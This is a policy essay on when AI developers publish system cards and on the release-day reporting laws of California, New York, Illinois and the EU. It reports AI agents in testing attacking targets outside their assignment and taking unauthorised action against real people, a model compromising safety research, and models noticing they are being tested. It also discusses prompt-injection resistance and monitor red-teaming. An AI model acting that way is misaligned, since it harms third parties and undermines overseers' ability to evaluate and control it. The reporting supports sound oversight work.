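Cards can run to more than 300 pages, and the time needed to read them makes the problem worse. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes a week around the start of September 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. Developers often run different tests, and even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. A careful reader could hardly have finished comparing the evidence for one release, let alone objected to it, before the next came out.

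Critics should concede that a same-day card can't influence the launch, but it serves the other two purposes better. The first customers can check the model's limitations before they rely on it, and the share of use that takes place without a card, shown in the table above, falls to zero. The developer also has to finish its tests by launch day if it wants to report them. The reversal of Fable 5's hidden limits took only two days because people could read about them from the start.

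Publishing a card on time therefore has some value even if nobody outside the company has a say in the launch. To have a say, outsiders would need the results while the developer could still change its mind. Anthropic has shown that a card can come out before general release. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that when Anthropic published the card for that model earlier in 2026, it was giving the model only to cybersecurity firms. The rest of the public could read about the model's dangers before Anthropic had decided whether to let them use it.

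## What users, researchers and governments learn from a late report

A card that comes out too late to influence a launch can still help the businesses, researchers and governments that act later. Defenders of late reports can add that a developer knows more about a model after a month of public use, so a later report may be better. This defence is convincing for readers who can wait or who get their information another way, but much weaker for people the model affects from the first day.

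### What a developer can add later

Some additions are simple corrections. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the test wrongly. A clinic that read the card before then would have seen the wrong scores. In April, Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Mythos Preview after one day. It removed a quotation that came from another model and updated the findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

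Outside testers may also need more time than a launch schedule allows. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of those days. At the highest reasoning setting, the model showed that it suspected it was being tested in about half the samples. Apollo therefore thought the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial evidence in either direction. A longer study might have been more conclusive, but OpenAI would have had to delay either the launch or the publication of the results.

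The best argument for a later report is that some evidence doesn't exist on release day. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Its list of publications shows that UK AISI then published a study on 23 October of why Mythos 5 had attacked targets outside its assignment. Anthropic had released that model 136 days earlier. UK AISI also used recent incidents of this kind to design a new test for GPT-6 Astra, so findings that come too late for a model's first users may still protect users of later models.

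Developers can get some of this evidence in advance. Anthropic included reports from pilot use in the Fable 5 card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step. OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned actions 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The simulated records resembled the real ones closely but not perfectly. When another model had to identify the real record in a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

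Nearly all these corrections and follow-up studies concern models that already had a card on release day, so they are good reasons to publish a second report but don't justify withholding the first.

### Businesses and the people who read for them

Even a company that takes months to choose a model can't wait much longer than a few weeks for its system card, because developers now replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so if GPT-6 Astra's card had been as late as GPT-4o's, it would have come out after GPT-6.2 Astra. Individual employees can also try a model on the day it is released, however long their company takes to choose one.

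Mowshowitz's reading of the GPT-5.5 system card shows what a business can learn from a card at any point in a model's life. OpenAI's models had become about two-thirds less likely to delete data by accident since GPT-5.2-Codex, and could now recover from about half of the remaining cases. He thought this was a real improvement, but not enough to let the model delete files without worrying. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3 per cent less often because each answer included more claims.

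Mowshowitz also noticed that GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3 per cent of the attacks in OpenAI's test, down from 99.8 per cent, so the failure rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent. He thought the older model's score was too high for a realistic test, and checked it against a result for that model in one of Anthropic's cards.

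Probably few customers read system cards closely. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which is roughly two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Many businesses presumably rely on the launch announcement or on someone who has read the card for them.

A launch announcement can be a poor substitute for the system card. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding compared the two for the security firm Socket within days of the launch. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and that Astra never did. The announcement left out UK AISI's findings, described in the card, that Astra had attacked targets outside its assignment in simulations. Gooding also found limits on Astra's hacking ability, as Irregular,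 a security lab, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

A customer who relies on someone like Gooding or Mowshowitz to analyze a system card has to wait for the card and then for the analysis. Google published its first Gemini 2.5 Pro card more than three weeks after releasing the model, so no analysis of the card could have appeared sooner.

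Gooding was writing partly for people who maintain open-source software, which anyone can inspect and offer to improve. These maintainers may have to deal with other people's AI agents, and Gooding points out that when they review an agent's contribution, they probably won't know what task it was working on. Unlike a cautious business, which can refuse to use a model until its system card appears, maintainers can't postpone the arrival of other people's agents, so for them a card published the day after release is already late.

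### What researchers can compare and check

Google's late, fuller card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was still useful to researchers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the safety documents of seven developers. It credited Google with a high level of detail on hacking, AI research and deceptive behaviour. It found no safety evaluations in DeepSeek's report on R1 and no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3. If the institute had made its comparison in mid-April, when only Google's first card was available, it would have had no dangerous-capability results from Google to assess.

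Google's technical report seems to have appeared too late even for this comparison. The institute described it as forthcoming, although Google had published it on 17 June, presumably after the institute had finished collecting evidence on the company. A five-week delay did not harm the comparison, but a twelve-week delay meant that it left out the most detailed document.

The contents of a card are usually a bigger problem for researchers than its date. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Many familiar benchmarks no longer separate the best models, because those models all score near the maximum. Harder benchmarks solve that problem but prevent comparison with older models. OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in its earlier cards directly with those in the GPT-6 Astra card, because its tests,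 graders and policies change. A researcher who wants to measure progress therefore depends on the developer to test the old and new models together.

Developers don't always provide that comparison. Mowshowitz wanted to know how much GPT-5.5 Pro improved on GPT-5.4 Pro in dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI had left the older Pro version out of its charts. He also complained that OpenAI reported how well its classifiers detected "level 3" severity incidents without defining that level. The classifiers caught 20 of 21 clear cases, but only 69 per cent when OpenAI widened the set to 63 borderline ones. The GPT-6 Astra card defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI may not have been responding to Mowshowitz, but criticism of one card can plausibly improve the next, even if the criticism comes after launch week.

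#### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's own testing software, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but thought Anthropic gave more information about how its models compared with rivals' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

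Simula also accuses Anthropic of quietly reporting worse safety results beneath a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in conversations about self-harm and, by Simula's account, in resisting prompt injection. UK AISI found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

The accusation is only partly fair, because Anthropic mentions the self-harm problem in the card's executive summary. But on prompt injection, the summary highlights a record result on one outside test and leaves out UK AISI's finding. A business that read only the summary would have missed that finding, which may be the most worrying result in the document.

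Simula published its analysis while Fable 5 was switched off, between 12 June and 1 July. By then Anthropic's card had been out for between three days and about three weeks. If the card had come out that long after the model's release, the analysis would have been just as useful for studying reporting practices. The analysis's warnings would have reached customers later, but publishing the card on release day would not have made it easier to check the results that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce.

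### Who knew about GPT-6 Astra?

UK AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI had begun releasing the model 25 days earlier. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) confirms that UK AISI tested the model before the public release.

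The British government therefore had at least some of these results before the public had the model. So did OpenAI, which summarised UK AISI's main findings in the card it published on 3 September. The card's change log shows no sign that OpenAI added the summary later, and Gooding wrote about the findings within days. This means the public could also have learned of them on release day, but only by reading far into a long document.

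The card did not compare Astra with the older models on UK AISI's new test. OpenAI wrote in its launch summary that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but UK AISI's comparison suggested the opposite. Both can be true because the tests were different. A company deciding in September whether to move its agents from Sol to Astra would have wanted to see both results, so the 25-day delay mattered to it.

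It is unclear whether UK AISI could have published the comparison on release day. The rates in its report differ from those in the card, so it may have done more work or counted differently in the weeks between. When OpenAI published the card, UK AISI was already investigating whether the model behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. As of 28 September, it still regarded this possibility as the main limitation of the results.

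#### The December warning

The prime minister saw UK AISI's next results on these models before the public did. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had both taken control of part of a simulated company network it had built to be hard to attack. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* says the prime minister saw the findings before he spoke the previous day about keeping people in control of AI. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Astra 89 days earlier.

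The report led to action even though it was late. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC also warned against reading too much into the test. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the simulated company had no security staff to respond to an attack.

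Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said none of the advice was new and only the urgency had changed. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity on release day, so network defenders who read the card in September had reason to hurry. But someone who runs a hospital's computers is probably more likely to act on NCSC advice than on an AI company's system card.

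Some defenders may have lost time to prepare. Haigh cites UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by four to six months. If that lag is counted from 3 September, anyone might be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, without OpenAI's safeguards, between early January and early March 2027. An organisation that began preparing on 3 September would have four to six months, and one that waited for the December report would have about one to three. Defenders lost this time only if UK AISI could have warned them earlier, which is uncertain because it first had to build the network.

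#### Governments with and without access

A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to tracking trends. UK AISI drew on two years of evaluations for its first Frontier AI Trends Report, in December 2025. In 2026 it found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind hosted ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A card that was three weeks late would hardly have changed that estimate. But the UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it aims to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

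Developers give UK AISI confidential access, though not always in time, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A government without such an arrangement must rely on allies or published documents, so its officials know little more than the public when a card is late.

### Can outsiders test the model instead?

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it without waiting for the developer's card. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation prepare a standard set of tests. They would run it on every major model released without a substantial card, as soon as the public could use the model, and publish the results. Four existing tests would be enough to start with. A team that was ready could probably have produced its first scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro within days of release, well before Google published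 its first card for the model.

The two thought cost was the main obstacle, although potential funders had shown some interest. Running a test can be cheap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a typical run on UK AISI's simulated network cost $168, but UK AISI had spent five months building the network. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did on its first attempt. Independent testers would have to keep paying for new tests as models become able to pass the old ones.

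A bigger limitation is that ordinary customers can't switch off a hosted model's safeguards. Gooding notes that GPT-6 Astra refused at launch to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. An outsider using the public version therefore couldn't have repeated UK AISI's tests. This matters more to a government that wants to know what the model could do if someone stole it than to a business, which will use the same restricted version.

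Even invited testers don't see everything. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning, so it had to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each model suspected it was being tested.

Testing after release can find flaws that earlier work missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American testing centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the system, and later attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. The team first thought attackers couldn't use them, but after further analysis found that they could. Outsiders without that early access might have taken longer to find the flaws, or never found them.

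Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone with enough computing power can run them without the developer's filters. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American hosted models.

Independent testing also carries risks. UK AISI's July incident happened during a routine test, after it had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. On 1 October it published an update on its security improvements and the work that remained. A team of three with a small budget would have more trouble containing a capable model than a government institute does.

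Outside tests cannot replace a developer's record of what it knew. If outsiders had measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking ability in early April 2025, customers might have learned of any risk sooner, but the results would not have shown whether Google had run its own tests before release.

### Who can afford to wait

Researchers who compare models lose little from a delay of a few weeks, as long as the full results arrive before they finish collecting evidence. Businesses that take their time choosing a model also lose little, if they keep it out of their systems until the report arrives. A government that has tested the model confidentially loses little too, at least for its own planning.

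A late system card is worst for customers who connect a new model to their email or code in its first week, open-source maintainers who have to deal with other people's agents, and organisations that need time to secure their networks. It also affects governments without early access, which can't warn anyone about results they haven't seen. Customers can wait for the card before using the model, but many maintainers and network defenders will never be customers, so they don't have that option.

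## What the law requires and when

The pledges of 2023 and 2024 did not oblige any company to publish its test results by a particular day. California changed that for the largest models on 1 January 2026, when a state law made release day the deadline for a public report. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same rule, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union expects a detailed confidential report by release day, or up to 15 business days later, but sets no deadline for publishing one. If California's law had existed in March 2025 and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's first card would have been 22 days late, though it might not have missed any European deadline.

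### California's release-day rule

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. A system card meets this requirement if it contains the required information. The law has no grace period, so a report published the day after deployment is late.

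The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model's rank against its rivals makes no difference. OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 no card because it was "not a frontier model", meaning that better ones existed, but that reason would not excuse a model above the threshold. The law would not cover a developer that reached the same ability with computing below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

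The threshold can also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a late card breaks the law, because developers don't have to state how much computing they used. The California Legislature seems to have foreseen this problem, since it told the department to consider definitions that people other than the developer could verify.

#### What the report contains

Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. None of that concerns safety tests. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, has to report on those. It must add summaries of:

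- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent of outside evaluators' involvement;
- the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

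A developer can therefore meet the deadline without reporting anything about prompt injection, privacy or bias. That makes SB 53 of little use to a business that wants to connect a new model to its email. Even some warnings about hacking might fall outside the definition. Google's alert about Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned a model that could make a major cyberattack much cheaper, but such an attack might not meet the definition if the people planning it supervised the model closely.

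Because the law requires only summaries, a company doesn't have to publish a separate full report. Google listed no such report for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that is not a breach if the model's card summarised the results.

A "substantially modified version" of an existing model also needs a new report. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial, which gives it considerable freedom. The developer of a Pro version could plausibly argue that it hasn't modified the model and only uses more computing power on each question.

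#### Redactions and private summaries

Developers may remove information from the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

Under SB 53, a company can cut parts of its report that it finds too sensitive, but it still has to publish the rest by release day. This weakens one of the better excuses for a late card, that the developer needed time to remove anything useful to an attacker. The developer has to set aside time for that before the launch.

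A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, but need not publish, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The bill originally required public disclosure of such assessments, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists the change among the bill's amendments.

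OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so the law did not require a public transparency report. But if OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model inside the company, it had to send the state a summary of that assessment. On a three-month schedule, the summary could have reached officials well after OpenAI had decided what to do with the model.

#### Was an earlier draft stricter?

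A floor analysis for the California Legislature describes the report as due "before deploying" a model, but this is probably shorthand. LegiScan's summary of the Illinois bill, in *IL SB0315* (2026), uses the same two words, although the bill itself allows same-day publication. The phrase alone is poor evidence that any draft of SB 53 had a stricter deadline than the final law, which also allows same-day publication.

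Lawmakers did weaken the bill in other ways. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A version that the California State Assembly analysed would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the Act's main text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same deadline, computing and revenue thresholds, and list of contents as SB 53. It covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York.

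New York supervises the companies more closely. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries of internal risk every three months unless it agrees to another schedule with the developer. The office can also consider further reporting or publication requirements when it writes its rules, so New York could require more than a release-day summary without passing another law.

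Illinois followed in 2026. Its House passed the bill 110 to 0 in May, and the governor signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts it as the third state law built on the same template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Large developers must also provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, which should help researchers compare companies.

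The Illinois reports are probably due from 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2028 for transparency reporting and audits, but the bill applies that date only to the safety framework and the audits. The earlier date is awkward because, during 2027, a company would have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. In practice this hardly matters, because a large developer that also sells its models in California already needs both the framework and the reports.

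#### The Illinois audit

From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the part of the law that contains the deadline. The auditor gets unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy of it and a summary of the findings.

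Developers' own lists may show outsiders only when a company last changed a system card, but an auditor could look up when the company first published it. The answer might come a year or more after the release, so the audit would help courts and regulators more than customers.

### The EU's confidential report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's Code of Practice that deals with the most advanced models. Companies choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the underlying obligations in the EU's AI Act either way. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

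Under Measure 7.7, a company that has signed the Code gives the European AI Office access to a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The Model Report is much more detailed than the report California requires. It includes the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, all relevant test results, an account of how the company ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The company may not redact anything unless national security law requires it.

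The company can deliver this report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and any information about how the model changes the wider risks from AI, such as a new architecture that makes models much more capable. The detailed test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports can follow. Officials might therefore read the company's conclusion on release day and wait three weeks for most of the evidence.

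This extension covers only the paperwork. Under Measure 1.2, the company must still complete a full systemic risk assessment before it places the model on the market. A delay under this extension is therefore easier to defend than Google's in 2025, when outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had finished testing.

#### What the public gets

The public gets much less under Measure 10.2, which requires companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. When a summary is required, the measure sets no deadline for publishing it, so a company could send officials the Model Report on release day,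 publish the summary two months later and still comply.

In California, anyone can read the summary on release day, but the state has no automatic right to the evidence behind it. In the EU, officials receive the evidence, but the public may get nothing.

The Code is stricter than SB 53 about some changes after release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that seriously undermines the company's case for releasing it, it must finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the change. The Code's examples include an increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer questions. A Pro version might therefore need an updated report in Europe even if it doesn't need a new one in California. Companies must also usually update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

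#### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers come from the Act, so a late Model Report would not automatically lead to a fine. But a company that ignored the Code's deadline would find it harder to use the Code as evidence that it had obeyed the Act.

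| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | Commission can enforce the AI Act from 2 August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Public report | By release day | By release day | By release day | Summary only if necessary, with no date |
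| Confidential report | Internal-use risks, normally every three months | Internal-use risks, normally every three months | Internal-use risks, normally every three months | Full Model Report by release day, or up to 15 business days later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
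| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro under these rules

None of these deadlines applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. If SB 53 had been in force, Google would have had to publish a report by 25 March, so its first card would have been 22 days late.

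That card would probably have failed the content requirements too, because a large developer has to summarise its results and Google had left out the results of its dangerous-capability tests. The longer card of 28 April included them, so Google might not have complied until 34 days after release.

All of this assumes that training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter named Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model with systemic risk, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower, so California's law may not have covered it.

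SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule could have mattered as much as the deadline. If Google in fact ran its dangerous-capability tests after the release, California could have asked about the words "prior to release" in the first card as well as the card's date.

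#### One business day too late in Europe

The fifteenth weekday after 25 March 2025 was 15 April. If Google had sent the AI Office a Model Report on the day it published its first card, the report would have exceeded the longest permitted delay by one business day. A report sent with the longer card on 28 April would have exceeded it by nine weekdays, or seven excluding Good Friday and Easter Monday.

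The result depends on the starting date. If the count starts on 29 March, when free users got the model, the deadline moves to 18 April at the earliest, and a report on 16 April is on time. Google would have had a weak case for that date, though, because it had already supplied the model to subscribers.

The Code's deadline applies to the confidential Model Report, so the dates of the public cards don't show whether a developer met it. Google could have given the AI Office a complete Model Report on 25 March and published its card on 16 April, or in June, without missing any date in the Code. Meeting the deadline would therefore not have shortened customers' wait for the card.

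Google might have had more trouble with the requirement to finish the risk assessment first. If Kevin Bankston was right that the company had not completed its testing, it would have breached that requirement even if it filed its report promptly. Officials with the full Model Report would also have been much better able than the public to find out whether the testing was complete.

#### Cases since January 2026

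SB 53 could apply to Gemini 4 Argon, because restricted access normally counts as deployment under California law. Google complied if it published the card with the announcement and only revised it later, which would be normal. But outsiders can't rule out that the card came out up to 13 days after the announcement.

They also cannot tell whether xAI published its card for Grok 4.6 on time. The law requires each developer to state the model's release date in its report, but not the date it published the report. Requiring the publication date as well would make compliance much easier to check.

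### Who can act on a late report

In each of the three states, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty over a missing or late report. A customer who relied on a model before its card came out can't bring a case under these laws.

California's maximum fine of $1 million applies only to large developers, which must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The fine is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to make a company postpone a major launch, though the publicity of a lawsuit might.

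SB 53 also leaves it unclear whether each day of delay is a separate violation. The penalty depends on severity, so a court would probably treat a three-month delay more harshly than a one-day delay, but the maximum could be the same for both. New York and Illinois do have a daily penalty of $1,000, but it applies when large developers don't file a required statement about who owns and runs them, or don't correct false information in it.

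California's law requires smaller frontier developers to publish the basic report by release day, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The attorney general can see when a system card was published but may need an insider to learn what the company left out. If employees who manage the risk of serious incidents report a violation to the attorney general, SB 53 protects them and keeps their reports out of public records. The first official summary of these reports, with identifying details removed, isn't due until 2027.

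California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, showed that he is willing to sue a large developer when he sued OpenAI, but the complaint that ITPro quoted was about loss of control, not a late report.

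## Publishing before release or on a fixed schedule

California, New York and Illinois all set release day as the deadline for a public report. A report published that day helps the first customers, but its readers can't influence the launch. In 2026, Anthropic published a full card for Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released a related model to everyone, and OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability four weeks before it began rolling the model out. Developers can also report at regular intervals, or soon after something goes wrong, even when they have no model to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

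### The card for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published the card on 7 April 2026. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) gives its length as 244 pages. Anthropic had decided not to offer the model to the public, largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, and only for cybersecurity. Mowshowitz called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that the public initially could not use at all.

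For those organisations it was an ordinary card, published at about the time they got access. Everyone else could read it 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. They learned that AI's hacking ability had improved sharply, and that Anthropic still thought the risk of catastrophe was low. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. It also thought the model described in the card fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

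Anthropic said it would use the findings to shape later releases and their safeguards. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei calls Mythos Preview perhaps the most emblematic evidence of how powerful and risky AI has become. Publishing a card before release should mainly allow outside readers' objections to change the developer's plans, but it is unclear whether any objection did so for Fable 5.

The public also got a different model from the one in the April card. *Behold Mythos!* describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as updates of Mythos Preview, and says that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry. Someone who relied on the April card in June would not have known about those restrictions, or about Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. Anthropic therefore had to write a second card for release day.

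Publishing early left time to fix mistakes. Along with the card, Anthropic published a separate assessment of the risk that the model would act against its developer's intentions. Three days later it made a significant clarification, listed in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), that its testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors the model. This matters to anyone judging how likely Anthropic was to catch a misbehaving model. The public still had two months before the model's release, but if the report had come out on release day, a customer might already have been using the model when the correction appeared.

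### Four weeks' warning about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its information about Astra in pieces. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave no test scores, but said that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

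OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) published the scores on 1 September and confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a second version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In other exercises, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

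OpenAI still would not say when it would release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later.

| Document | Date in 2026 | What the public learned | Days before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview card | 7 April | Full test results, for an earlier version | 63, counted to Fable 5 |
| First Astra warning | 7 August | A possible Critical rating, without scores | 27 |
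| *Path to Astra* | 1 September | The confirmed rating, some scores, the main safeguards | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra card | 3 September | Full test results | 0 |

Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, did act on the notice. On 4 September it published *Preparing for Impact* (2026), which told technology organisations and security administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. But that was 28 days after the first warning and a day after the rollout began. ThaiCERT was responding to the confirmed rating, which is easier to act on than a statement that OpenAI "cannot rule out" something. If other defenders also waited for a firm answer, they had two days of useful notice.

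The early notice was also more flattering than the card, as the launch announcement would be. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but did not mention UK AISI's less favourable findings until the card. The card came two days later, so the delay did little harm. Had the gap been a month, people could have spent it making plans based on the results the developer chose to highlight.

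### What early notice costs

Rivals can learn from an early card. They had nine weeks to study Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do before Fable 5 came out. They would have read much the same thing on release day, so the early card mainly gave them a head start. A developer can also leave out how much computing it used or how it trained the model. OpenAI's first warning about Astra gave rivals even less information, mainly that such a model was possible.

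Attackers can't use a model before its release, which favours publishing early, but announcing that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also makes it more attractive to steal. This could make theft more likely if the company hasn't yet secured the model's weights. OpenAI said in its 7 August post that it was strengthening the protection of its model weights.

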